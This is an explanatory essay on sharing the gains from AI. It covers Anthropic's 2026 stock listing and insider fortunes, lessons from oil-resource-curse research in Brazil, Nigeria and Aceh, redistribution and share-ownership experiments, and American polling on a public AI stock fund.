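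SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Many of the employees who became millionaires had worked there for more than ten years, whereas Anthropic was only five years old when it listed. Voters who judge fortunes by effort, as in Alesina and Angeletos' model, might find these employees' fortunes easier to accept than those at Anthropic. They might feel differently about Musk. Gerut reports that SpaceX gave him 1.3 billion restricted shares in the months before the listing, potentially worth $650 billion to $700 billion if he meets targets that include a colony on Mars. His fortune is already about $900 billion, more than twice the largest total for everyone at Anthropic combined.

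Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, has been on the stock market since 1999. Its employees receive part of their pay in shares and have been able to sell them since then, so there was no single day when the market priced their combined wealth. Nvidia is also an outside shareholder in the AI developers that buy its chips, and it committed $10 billion to Anthropic stock alongside the listing. If public anger follows news coverage, people may react more to a sudden listing than to equally large gains that build up over years.

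### How much of it is rent

The value of Anthropic's executive pay depends heavily on when it is measured. The company valued the stock and options in the 2025 pay of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, at about $13 million. Gerut estimates that the same stock and options would be worth about $330 million, or 25 times as much, if Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion, which it briefly exceeded on its first day of trading.

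The size of an outside investor's return gives a rough test of whether part of the gain is rent. Amazon put in about $18 billion and holds shares and notes worth about $289 billion, sixteen times as much. If the only other possible outcome was losing everything, the investment was a fair bet at about a 6% chance of success. Anyone who thinks Amazon's chances were better than that has to count part of the gain as rent. The break-even chance would be lower still if Amazon could have recovered some of its money in a failure. This calculation ignores what Amazon could have earned elsewhere, but even 20% a year would have turned $18 billion into only $31 billion over three years.

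Employees took a different risk, because they gave up pay instead of investing cash. Today their best alternative is often a job at another AI company, which changes how much of their pay is rent. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example, who earns $900,000 a year, $600,000 of it rent, could earn $850,000 at a rival AI company. Measured against that offer, her rent is only $50,000. A $200,000 tax on one company's staff would send her to the rival, but she would stay if the same tax applied to all AI pay, unless she could move abroad. Governments can therefore collect much more of the rent by taxing the whole industry than by taxing a single company.

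Existing taxes already collect some of insiders' gains. In the United States, stock units count as wages when employees receive the shares, and the top federal income tax rate is 37%. If the share price stayed at $83, taxes on the 1.03 billion stock units would raise up to $31 billion over the years in which they vest, or about $93 per American. A 10% levy on all the employees' awards would raise less, at $68 per American, though Anthropic can generally deduct the same pay from its taxable profits, which reduces the government's net gain from the income tax. This money goes into the general budget, where few people would recognise it as a share of the gains from AI, so it seems unlikely to create the loyal supporters that Pierson's policy feedback depends on. Founders generally owe nothing on their shares until they sell, and all seven have pledged to give most of theirs away.

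Price swings make any single valuation unreliable. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on November 19, then fell to nearly $83 the next day before closing at $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Employees' awards were worth $322 billion at the peak and about $90 billion less at the next day's low, a difference of $17 million per employee. Staff couldn't have sold most of their shares at the peak, because they were allowed to sell no more than 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company reported its 2026 results. A one-off levy based on the first day's peak would have taxed most of them on money they never had a chance to collect.

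## Oil and mineral money: what the statistical studies found

Governments had to decide what to do with sudden gains from oil and minerals long before AI, and economists have spent three decades measuring the results. The first studies compared whole countries and concluded that resource exporters grow slowly, a result that later researchers have largely explained away. Studies within a single country are more convincing. In Brazil, local governments received a lot of oil money and residents saw little of it, which gives people a reason to distrust a public fund even if they like the idea of one.

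### Growth across countries

Sachs and Warner (1997), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, compared countries' exports of farm products, minerals and fuels as a share of national output in 1970 with their growth over the next twenty years. The average share was 16%. A country with a share of 32% grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than a country that started equally rich and had the average share, which would leave it about a quarter poorer after twenty years. Their lowest estimate is 0.6 points, which would leave it about a tenth poorer. The gap remained when they allowed for trade policy, investment and the rule of law, and when they excluded oil exporters.

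Resource wealth may slow growth for several reasons. When a boom makes a country richer, people spend more on things like construction and restaurants, which pull workers out of manufacturing. Economists call this Dutch disease, and it slows growth if factories are where workers learn the most. Rival groups may also stop producing things and fight over the resource money.

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, built a model of that fight. Each entrepreneur either runs a business or becomes a "grabber", who lives off the resource money through influence or corruption. Institutions determine how much of the money a business owner gets compared with a grabber. The score is 0 if grabbers get everything and 1 if both get the same. If R is the resource money and P is the total profit when everyone runs a business, nobody turns to grabbing as long as the score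 is at least

R / (R + P)

Suppose business profits would be 300. With resource money of 100, a score of 0.25 for institutional quality is enough to keep everyone in business. With resource money of 300, the country needs a score of 0.5, so a larger windfall requires better institutions. Below the threshold, extra resource money makes the whole country poorer, because each entrepreneur who gives up a business also shrinks the market for the others.

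Mehlum and colleagues used Sachs and Warner's data for 87 countries to test whether the effect of resources on growth depends on the quality of institutions. Their index of institutional quality runs from 0 to 1 and covers things like corruption and the risk that the state will seize property. In a country that scores 0.5, a resource export share 16 points higher goes with growth about 1.1 points a year slower. The harm disappears at 0.93, a score that only 15 of the countries reach, including Norway and the United States. When they count only minerals, which are easier to steal than farmland, institutions matter more and the harm disappears at about 0.6.

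The timing of these scores is a weakness. Sachs and Warner's rule-of-law measure dates from 1982, so an oil boom or slump in the 1970s could already have changed it. Mehlum and colleagues answer that resources and institutions are only weakly correlated.

Brunnschweiler and Bulte, in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, objected to Sachs and Warner's measure of resources, which was exports as a share of the economy. If two countries each export $10 billion of copper, but one has an economy of $100 billion and the other's has shrunk to $25 billion in a civil war, their export shares are 10% and 40%. The second looks far more "resource-rich" only because of the war. Brunnschweiler and Bulte argue that the export share measures dependence on resources, which results from bad institutions and policies. After they corrected for this, dependence no longer slowed growth, and countries with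 more valuable minerals in the ground grew faster. They concluded that the curse may be a red herring.

That reply also had problems. van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of “Red Herrings”*, point out that the World Bank had no data on many mineral reserves and valued them at about 18 times one year's resource income. The measure of underground wealth therefore partly reflected how much a country was already extracting. Brunnschweiler and Bulte had also accidentally used income figures in current instead of constant dollars. With better data on reserves, van der Ploeg and Poelhekke found neither a curse nor a blessing on average. Resource income helped growth in stable economies, but it made unstable economies even less stable, which slowed their growth.

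### Oil and democracy

Growth figures don't show who controls the money. Political scientists have instead asked whether oil helps rulers avoid elections, since a ruler with oil income can keep taxes low and buy support.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to follow each country over time. Comparing countries with each other, such as Norway with Nigeria, would confuse the effect of oil with the effects of their other differences. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only 8 seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

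Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis on the same data. They accept that many oil states became more democratic, but say that countries without oil did so much faster and that the country-by-country comparison left those countries out. They also argue that the analysis should start much later than 1800. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person a year, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the economic rent. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often.

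The size of the effect is less certain. If Andersen and Ross date the change to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by 1 point over five years, compared with 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They concede that they cannot prove that the takeovers caused the change. But in a review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) judges the evidence robust that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

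This bears on the fear in *Position* that a government living off AI revenue would stop needing its citizens. Andersen and Ross argue that the political damage began when governments took over the rents from companies. A very large public AI fund could therefore pose a danger that private fortunes do not. But they also cite studies in which oil kept dictators in power and had no average effect on existing democracies. So voters in the United States or South Korea have less to fear from such a fund than people who cannot remove their government.

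### The missing money in Brazil

Towns in the same country share a national government and legal system, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that spoil comparisons between countries. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2009) uses the luck of geography along Brazil's coast to compare municipalities. Petrobras, the national oil company, must pay close to 10% of the value of its output in royalties, and municipalities receive roughly 30% of that. In the 25 municipalities with the most oil per person, royalties supplied about 30% of local government revenue in 2000.

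Offshore oil is useful for studying public money because it affects towns mainly through their local budgets. The rigs are at sea and most of the workers come from elsewhere. In 1970, before the offshore discoveries, the towns that later got oil money looked much like the others.

Local governments reported spending about 83 centavos for each extra real (100 centavos) of oil revenue. Caselli and Michaels then checked what residents had received.

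| Area | Reported spending per extra real | What changed for residents |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban services | nearly 20 centavos | No clear improvement, and more people living in favelas |
| Education | about 13 centavos | Around four more teachers per million reais, five years later |
| Transport | about 13 centavos | No detectable increase in municipal roads |
| Health | about 10 centavos | Around one more hospital per 100 million reais |
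| Payments to households | about 5 centavos | Poverty and unemployment payments fell |

The gap was large in education, where each million reais of oil revenue was associated with about 130,000 reais of reported spending. If all of that paid for four teachers, each cost about 32,000 reais, eight times the average income per person.

Average household income did not rise. The poorest fifth gained about 10 centavos for each real the town received. Caselli and Michaels compare this with an equal split of the money, which would have raised every group's income by a full real. By this measure, such a citizen dividend would have done about ten times as much for the poorest residents as the local government did.

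Some of the money seems to have gone to people inside local government. Municipal employees lived in bigger houses in oil-rich towns, but other residents did not. News reports mentioning a mayor alongside corruption or embezzlement were more common where total oil output was very high, and so were federal police operations. The link was with total output, not output per person, which makes sense if the temptation depends on how much money passes through one mayor's office.

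This evidence is indirect. Reporters and police may pay more attention to towns with a lot of oil. The results for offshore oil depend heavily on a few places, and the estimates for schools and health are too imprecise to rule out honest spending. But hiring a teacher or sending a payment takes little time, so delays probably don't explain all of the missing money.

Government transfers can cause similar problems to oil money. Brazil's federal government sends money to municipalities under a formula that jumps at certain population sizes, so a town just above a threshold gets more than a nearly identical town just below it. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, compared such towns and found that the extra money increased observed corruption and lowered the average education of candidates for mayor. They argue that a bigger budget lets a mayor take more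 while still providing the services voters expect, which makes the office more attractive, especially to people with poorer prospects elsewhere.

Incumbents were also more likely to win re-election, according to Todesco's *More Transfers, More Corruption*, a summary from Bocconi University. So insider capture provoked no backlash in these towns. This seems to count against the idea that capture builds support for sharing, but voters may not have known what they were losing. Caselli and Michaels cite a survey in the largest oil-producing municipality, where many residents had little idea how much money the town received.

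When insiders capture money that passes through a public budget, the quality of the scheme seems to suffer more than its popularity. A dividend of a known amount would make theft easier to notice, because a resident who expects 500 reais and receives 50 can tell that something is wrong without an auditor.

### Disappointment before the first barrel

Expecting oil and gas money can harm an economy before the money arrives, since giant discoveries typically take years to produce revenue. In *Evidence for a Presource Curse?* (2017), the economists James Cust and David Mihalyi compared growth after such discoveries with International Monetary Fund forecasts. They found that growth fell short, mainly in countries with weak political institutions.

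An economy can fall short of a forecast because it slowed down or because the forecast was too optimistic. The reason hardly matters to a government that has borrowed against the forecast. Ghana found oil in 2007 and started pumping it in 2010. It ran up large deficits, and by 2014 it was asking the International Monetary Fund for help.

Expectations also affect what people think is fair. If politicians promise that a discovery will make everyone rich, an honest but modest payment can feel like theft. Researchers who find falling trust in a fund would need to ask what people had expected from it before blaming its managers.

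### Regions that demanded more

Oil regions often regard the national government as the insider, because they have the wells and the pollution but the money goes to the capital. Two of the best-known disputes, in Nigeria and in the Indonesian province of Aceh, ended with the region guaranteed a share of the revenue.

Nigeria's derivation rule returns a share of mineral revenue to the place it came from. At independence in 1960, the regions kept half of the royalties and rents from minerals on their territory. Military governments later cut the share to a few per cent as oil income grew. After years of protest in the Niger Delta, the 1999 constitution entitled the producing states to at least 13%.

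The violence got worse. From about the end of 2005, the Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta bombed pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, and one of its demands was a larger share for the region. Rising oil prices had increased both the payments and the potential loot, so we can't separate out the effect of the 13% share. But the money went to state governments rather than to residents. James Ibori, who governed the oil-producing Delta State from 1999 to 2007, pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering in a London court in 2012.

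Attacks fell sharply only after 2009, when the federal government offered fighters an amnesty and a monthly payment. They picked up again in 2016, after the government cut the programme's budget. The programme is a poor model for benefit-sharing because it paid fighters to stop their attacks, while people who had stayed peaceful got nothing and could see that violence was rewarded.

In Aceh, companies began developing a huge gas field in the 1970s, and most of the revenue went to Jakarta. The Free Aceh Movement took up arms in 1976 and told people that independence would make them as rich as Brunei. In 2001 Indonesia passed a law that gave Aceh 70% of its oil and gas revenue, but the war went on, and the government declared martial law in 2003. The peace agreement signed in Helsinki in August 2005 promised 70% again, and the fighting stopped.

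The share was the same both times, so it can't have been enough on its own to end the fighting. The 2005 agreement also allowed local political parties, freed prisoners and brought in foreign monitors. By then the army had weakened the rebels, and the tsunami of December 2004 had devastated the province. People who distrust a government have little reason to believe its promise of money unless they can enforce it.

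The regional shares have lasted, however. Nigeria's 13% rule has survived several presidents and a change of ruling party. Its defenders are a few states that each have a lot to lose, the kind of small group Olson expected to organise well.

### How far AI income resembles oil income

A public AI fund would create a risk of theft, because the people running it would be in the same position as the Brazilian mayors. Officials have no such access to an Anthropic employee's share options. The formula from Mehlum and colleagues implies that a larger fund needs stronger safeguards. Norway and Alaska have run oil funds for decades without that kind of collapse, so the danger is avoidable. AI companies can also seek rents directly, by lobbying for public contracts or for rules that keep rivals out.

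The tax argument fits AI less well for now. An oil state can stop taxing its people because oil revenue funds the government. Rich countries still depend on taxes from ordinary workers, and AI would have to replace much of the wage bill before that changed. South Korea comes closest to an oil state because Samsung and SK hynix could owe it a great deal of corporate tax. But they would pay it through the ordinary tax system, and they have an interest in how the government spends it.

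The problem of inflated expectations applies to AI almost unchanged. A stock-market listing, like an oil discovery, puts a price on profits that may be years away. A government that had promised a dividend based on the peak price of Anthropic's shares would have had to cut it by more than a quarter the next day, or borrow. Memory chips have the same problem, as Samsung's staff found when they lost their bonuses in 2024. If van der Ploeg and Poelhekke are right that unstable income causes most of the harm, a fund that pays out only what it has received, averaged over several years, would avoid much of it.

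The comparison between oil and AI fails most clearly because an AI company may be able to move, while an oil field cannot. If a company earns $10 billion a year from an oil field, the state can take most of what exceeds the company's costs and normal return, and somebody will still pump the oil. Suppose an AI company earns the same $10 billion, could move to a country that taxes profits at 15%, and would lose $1 billion a year by moving. Abroad, it would keep $7.5 billion after the tax and the loss from moving. Its home government can therefore collect at most $2.5 billion before the company would do better by leaving.

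Real AI companies are less mobile than that. They need chips, electricity and large numbers of specialised staff, and the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. A government can also tax sales to its own residents, which a company can't escape by moving its head office. Still, mobility limits how much governments can tax AI, especially in small countries, while oil royalties don't face this limit.

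The writers and artists whose work trained AI models may have the closest equivalent to the Niger Delta's claim on oil, though nobody's claim is quite the same. Theirs is also about something taken from them, but they are scattered across the world and have no territory or state government to press it.

Oil money can also reach governments sooner than AI money. Petrobras pays royalties on the value of its output, so the government gets money from the first barrel, whether or not the field makes a profit. Governments generally tax AI gains as profit, wages or capital gains, so much of the money may arrive years after insiders have become rich.

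In Brazil, the money reached the public budget first, and residents hardly knew it existed. With AI, the public has heard a great deal about the fortunes being made, but the budget has received comparatively little. The fact that Brazilian voters kept re-electing their mayors is therefore a poor guide to how people will react to gains they can see, though the Brazilian case is useful for judging what might happen to the money after a government collects it.

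## Experiments and surveys on who deserves a windfall

Experiments can show how people react to a windfall they know about, which Brazil's oil towns couldn't. Most of the relevant experiments involve money unrelated to AI. They suggest that people care a great deal about how the winners won, and that people often worry about inequality without supporting a government scheme to reduce it.

### Luck and merit in the United States and Norway

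In Alesina and Angeletos' model, support for sharing depends on whether voters think a fortune came from luck or effort. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden tested this in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*. They hired 1,334 people online to do short tasks and matched them in pairs, with one worker due to receive $6 and the other nothing. They then asked 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians to act as judges. Each judge could move any part of one pair's $6 to the other worker, and the researchers paid the workers what the judge decided.

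Some judges learned that the winner had won by lottery, and others learned that the winner had done the task better. The rest also judged a lottery, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar they gave the loser.

| Why one worker had the $6 | Americans who split equally | Norwegians who split equally |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Better work | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| A lottery, and sharing destroys money | 58.1% | 76.0% |

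Switching from a lottery to merit widened the gap that the average American left between the two workers by about $1.17, and the average Norwegian by about 91 cents. Destroying a dollar for every dollar moved had no clear effect on the gap in either country. In Meltzer and Richard's model, the median voter doesn't support higher taxes because taxes waste money, but these judges hardly cared about waste. The judges had no money of their own at stake, though, which makes it easier to be generous.

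Almås and colleagues estimate from these choices how common each view of fairness is. About 29% of Americans let a lottery winner keep everything, and about 15% split the money equally even when one worker had done better. Another 37.5% split lottery winnings but let the better worker keep more. The Norwegian figures are 14%, 36% and 42.5%. An argument over whether AI fortunes come from luck or skill would matter most to the third group, because the other two treat luck and skill alike.

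An AI fortune is harder to judge than a $6 prize because it usually mixes luck and merit. The judges in the experiment knew which worker had done better but not by how much. An excellent early Anthropic engineer may have made hundreds of times as much as an equally good engineer who joined a different start-up, and the judges did not have to decide how much of a gap like that counts as merit. Almås and colleagues call for more research on how people distinguish between different kinds of luck.

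A follow-up test by Almås and colleagues bears on whether people object more to taking back a fortune that insiders already hold than to sharing out a new one. The 1,340 new judges treated workers who knew what they had won almost the same as workers who didn't. Knowing about a small prize for a few days is a very weak version of holding shares for five years, but the result gives no support to the idea that an early claim counts for much by itself.

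### Facts about inequality and distrust of government

*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) reports that the richest 1% of US families took 9% of pre-tax income in 1970 and 22.4% in 2012. Over roughly the same period, Americans became slightly less likely to say that the government should reduce income differences, even if they thought their own income was below average. These trends are an uncontrolled test of whether larger fortunes at the top raise demand for sharing.

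One explanation is that people lacked information. Between January 2011 and August 2012, Kuziemko and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 Americans through an online job site and showed half of them interactive pages about inequality. That half could see where their household ranked by income, and what it would have earned if growth since 1980 had reached everyone equally. They also read that the economy had grown strongly in periods when top tax rates were high, and that very few estates pay the estate tax, the US tax on large inheritances.

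| Question | Without the information | Change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | up 10 points |
| The rich deserve their income | 18% | down 5 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | up 5 points |
| Preferred average tax rate on the top 1% | 30.2% | up 0.9 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69% | up 3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17% | up 36 points |
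| Trusts the government always or mostly | 16% | down 3 points |

The information made people worry more, but it substantially raised support only for the estate tax. Respondents had greatly overestimated how many families pay that tax, and the facts corrected their mistake. Information could have a similar effect on support for a levy on AI insiders. If voters fear that the levy would hit their own pensions, telling them that it would fall on a few thousand people may win more support than telling them how rich those people are.

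The fall in trust is small in percentage points but large relative to the starting level of 16%. Kuziemko and colleagues suspect that people partly blamed politicians for letting inequality grow. To test the effect of distrust separately, they asked some respondents about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout, which lowered trust in government without changing how much inequality people perceived. Support then fell for every anti-poverty policy except the minimum wage, which employers pay without a government office distributing it.

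That is close to the mixed outcome in which capture makes people want more redistribution but trust the means of delivering it less. It also helps explain why waste didn't bother the judges in the $6 experiment, who knew exactly how much money would be lost and that the rest would reach the other worker. Voters who distrust a public fund, by contrast, suspect that someone will take the money.

Distrust is only part of the explanation. In another test, Kuziemko and colleagues showed people what a family at the poverty line gets from programmes like food stamps, and support for most of those programmes rose. An appeal that only described the family's hardship had made people more concerned but had hardly changed which policies they wanted. A dividend of a stated amount, paid on a stated date, should gain support from being similarly concrete.

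The participants were volunteers from a job site. Those who saw the information pages were about ten percentage points more likely to quit before the end, although the main results held up in checks for this. A month after one round, 145 of its 1,039 respondents answered again, and 58% of the effect on views of the estate tax remained. Seeing the information barely changed how people planned to vote in the 2012 presidential election.

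Facts about automation seem to run into the same obstacle. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how many jobs machines might take. They became more worried about jobs, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration did not change. Those experiments came before ChatGPT and concerned people who might lose from AI. To test how voters react to people who got rich from AI, an experiment would have to tell voters about those fortunes.

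### How owning shares changes people's politics

Some proposals, such as universal basic capital, would give citizens assets. Owning assets may change people's political preferences, so adopting such a scheme could change public support for it.

Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly divided 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters into a control group and a group that received about $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian shares. The investors could trade part of their holdings every week for up to seven weeks around the 2015 election. In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties and 25% for left-wing ones. The investors were 4 to 5 percentage points less likely to vote for the right and 4 to 6 points more likely to vote for the left. The left-right split in Israel mostly concerns the conflict with the Palestinians, and the investors had become more willing to make concessions for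 peace. The effect on voting intentions persisted a year later.

People whose investments had ended before election day shifted at least as much as people who still had shares to protect, so the money at stake can't explain the change. Jha and Shayo think that following the market made people notice what conflict costs the whole economy. Participants' views on economic policy moved slightly to the right, if at all.

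A larger experiment in England measured economic views directly. VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, a summary by Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo, describes a sample of 2,700 adults, most of whom had never owned shares. Of these, 1,560 had £50 to invest over six weeks. Their views on fairness, redistribution and the role of luck moved to the right by 9% to 12% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, and most of the shift lasted a year. The shift was stronger among people who traded real company shares with real money. Trading with pretend money and placing bets tied to American sports results had no detectable effect.

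The investors also became more confident that ordinary people can do well in the stock market. This resembles the tunnel effect, in which people take others' gains as a sign that they will gain too. So a government that gave every citizen a small portfolio of AI shares might also reduce support for taxing large portfolios. It could avoid this by holding the shares in a common fund and sending out cash, since the experiment changed the views of people who made trades themselves, but nobody has tested that approach.

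The English result also suggests that employees paid in shares may grow less keen on redistribution for reasons beyond the tax they would owe, and that their opposition may be sincere.

### Whether people think public money is theirs

Once a fund exists, somebody has to monitor it. Scholars of the resource curse have long argued that people watch tax money much more closely than oil money because taxes come out of their own pockets. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) tested this with 1,863 citizens in 93 villages in Blora, a district in Java, Indonesia, that gets money from oil and gas.

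In the months before a local election, canvassers had some people pay a pretend tax to the district and told them how much of its budget came from taxes. The others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. The tax group was about 5 points more willing to monitor the budget and about 6 points more likely to send a postcard expressing dissatisfaction with the incumbent. They weren't more likely to send a postcard overall, so the pretend tax seems to have affected what people said on the postcards more than whether they sent one.

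Canvassers also gave a random half of each group figures on how the district had actually spent its money. The figures shocked people, and those in the windfall group cared as much about misused money as the taxpayers did. People who live off a windfall may therefore be slower to ask how it is spent, but no more forgiving once they find out. For an AI fund, regular published accounts could make up for much of the scrutiny that taxpayers would have given it. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that a team rerunning Paler's data and code reproduced seven of eight claims. The rerun checked the calculations but did not test whether the result would hold in another country.

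In *Taxation without Representation?*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues offered large representative samples in Ghana and Uganda the chance to sign petitions and give money to scrutinise government spending. About half took part, whether the revenue came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. De la Cuesta and Milner also found no evidence that aid makes people demand more accountability than oil does. A later version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests two reasons why taxes didn't prompt more scrutiny. Much tax in these countries is hidden in the price of goods, and people already feel strongly that oil and aid money belongs to them.

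That second reason may reconcile the studies, because Paler's pretend tax worked partly by making people feel that the budget was theirs. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea with laboratory-style games in both countries and a national survey experiment in Uganda. People who felt more ownership of public money demanded more from their government, wherever the money came from.

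People readily feel that they own the oil under their country, but an AI company's profits look like somebody else's property. Supporters of sharing therefore argue that the public helped to make AI. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that AI's foundations are publicly generated knowledge. Winning that argument would help a bill through Congress and, if the African results carry over, would also lead people to watch the fund more closely.

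Who hears about the money first can matter too. In *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?* (2020), Alex Armand and colleagues studied some 200 communities in northern Mozambique after the discovery of a huge gas field. In some, they gave information about the gas only to local leaders, who then did more to capture benefits for themselves. In others, they also informed residents and got them to discuss what to do, and those residents became more active in local affairs and violence fell. This is perhaps the closest thing to an experiment on insider capture, and it suggests that insiders' head start does harm when other people don't know about it. In the Anthropic listing, by contrast, newspapers around the world reported how much the staff had made.

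Justin Sandefur, Nancy Birdsall, James Fishkin and Mujobu Moyo brought together a random subset of a national sample in Tanzania to discuss the country's new gas wealth. The participants preferred spending on public services to direct payments. Tanzania is much poorer than the United States, and its clinics and schools need the money badly, so Americans might choose differently. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that people would choose a citizen dividend once they had thought about it.

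### The poll behind "seven in ten"

In July 2026, news outlets reported that nearly seven in ten Americans wanted AI companies to hand over half of their stock. The figure comes from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which the US polling firm Verasight ran on June 18 and 19. Verasight named no outside sponsor. It draws respondents from a panel whose members earn rewards for answering, and it weights their answers to match the adult population.

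Verasight told participants that a senator had recently proposed a law under which AI companies would have to hand over half of their shares to "a fund owned by the American public". They were then asked, "Do you support or oppose this proposal?" Of those who answered, 21% strongly supported it, 48% somewhat supported it, 20% somewhat opposed it and 12% strongly opposed it. The question had no "don't know" option.

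Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults, but only 849 of them saw this version. The other 841 saw the same question with Sanders named as the senator, and 64% of them supported the proposal. Some coverage missed the split. Tilo attributes the 69% to the whole sample, and Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, writes that support held up "even when the respondents were told" about Sanders, as if the same people had answered twice. Webull quotes Sanders as saying that 69% of Americans "support my bill", but that figure comes from the respondents who weren't told the proposal was his.

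The margin of error is 2.8 points for the full sample but about 4 points for half of it, so chance could explain the drop from 69% to 64%. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) shows a larger drop among Republicans, whose support fell from 59% to 48% when the question named Sanders. His name also raised strong support from 21% to 24% and strong opposition from 12% to 15%, as one might expect when a famous politician makes an unfamiliar idea partisan.

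The question did not mention that Sanders wants an independent, bipartisan commission to run the fund. Mentioning it might have raised support, because many people distrust politicians. So the question probably left out some facts that would raise support, as well as many that would lower it.

Support was fairly even across income groups, which doesn't fit the median voter model well. Poorer people should be much keener, because they usually own few shares and have the most to gain from an equal payout. People apparently weren't working out what they would get, and may have been saying what seemed fair to them, which would fit the $6 experiment better. Particular hostility to AI companies probably doesn't explain the support either. In the same survey, 37% said AI companies do more harm than good, compared with 40% for oil and gas companies.

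### How the answer changes with the question

Other polls from the same summer give quite different pictures of American opinion.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 18–19 | Support or oppose moving half of AI companies' stock to a fund that the public owns | 69% support |
| The same, with Sanders named | The same | 64% support |
| Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), June 3–8 | Tick any of seven policies to ask policymakers for | 39.9% tick an AI tax that funds a dividend for all |
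| A poll of voters in the newsletter Opinion Today, July | Whether it is appropriate for the federal government to own part of US companies | 19% yes, 49% no, 32% undecided |

The 40% in the earlier Verasight poll came first among the seven options, just ahead of free retraining at 37.3% and easier unemployment benefits at 36.3%. With 1,000 respondents, a lead that small means little. People often approve of an idea when asked about it but don't choose it from a list. Retraining shows the same pattern, since 80% of respondents to a Milken Institute and Harris poll wanted the government to start preparing workforce transition programmes now (Fortune 2026). If people agree with almost every way of helping when asked about each one separately, high support for any one of them is weak evidence of which they would fight for.

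The Opinion Today figure weakens the headline finding the most. Among voters with a view, 28% approved of the government owning part of companies, against 69% for the stock fund. The two questions differ in several ways; for example, only the fund question was specifically about AI companies. But a fund that "the American public" owns would in practice belong to some arm of the government. The words "federal government" probably remind people that they would have to trust it, and Kuziemko and colleagues found that such reminders reduce support.

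TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) warns that redistribution polls better in the abstract than in its specifics. It also objects to asking whether companies should be "forced" to hand over stock, although Verasight's question actually said "require". The missing specifics include who pays. If the fund took half of each company, existing shareholders, many of them ordinary savers, would keep about half of what they had. Someone with $10,000 of AI stock in a pension would lose about $5,000, and Sanders' projected payment of a little over $1,000 a year would take nearly five years to make up for that. A question that included both the loss and the payment might still win a majority, but neither Verasight poll asked one.

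### From an answer to lasting support

Many respondents probably had no opinion on a stock fund until Verasight asked for one. The stock question didn't let them say they were unsure, but some other questions in the same survey did, and many people chose that answer. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a model, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute. When asked who should have the final say in such disputes, 35% were unsure. A third couldn't say what motivates the regulations that AI companies propose.

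People can quickly change an opinion they formed on the spot. Schena (2026) points out that creating the fund would require many hard choices, and opponents could attack each one during a campaign. By then, voters would also know who proposed the bill. Nearly half of respondents only somewhat supported the proposal. The AI insiders who stand to lose billions would care far more. Olson expected small groups to beat large ones because of this kind of difference in motivation.

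Supporting a policy in a survey also requires no action. In the estate tax experiment, learning the facts raised support for the tax by 36 points, but the share of people who said they would petition their senator for it rose by only about 6 points, and nobody checked whether they did.

Opinion on AI is also changing, so any single poll is a poor guide. ZNetwork (2026), an opinion site, cites Bentley-Gallup research showing that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. Support for sharing the gains may be rising with concern about AI and could fall with it. Long-term trends are less volatile, and American demand for redistribution stayed flat or fell slightly while the top 1% more than doubled their share of income.

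Verasight's survey is still a useful baseline because it asked its question five months before Anthropic's listing, when few people had heard how much the company's employees would make. A pollster could now repeat the question word for word, first telling a random half of the sample about the employees' gains. Comparing the halves would show whether hearing about the gains raises support, and surveying the same people a year later would show whether the effect lasts. Adding "run by the federal government" to the question for some respondents would separate support for sharing from trust in the scheme.

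Measuring legitimacy would require a harsher question, because legitimacy means that people want to keep an arrangement even when ending it would pay them more. Sanders proposes to pay out 5% a year, so an annual dividend of $1,000 implies a fund worth about $20,000 for every American. Sooner or later a candidate would offer to hand over the $20,000 at once, and pollsters could ask people today whether they would take it.

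## Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Alaska and Norway built large public funds from oil revenue decades ago, and both funds have outlasted many governments. Alaska sends residents an equal cheque each year, while Norway spends its fund's income through the ordinary budget and makes no direct payments to residents.

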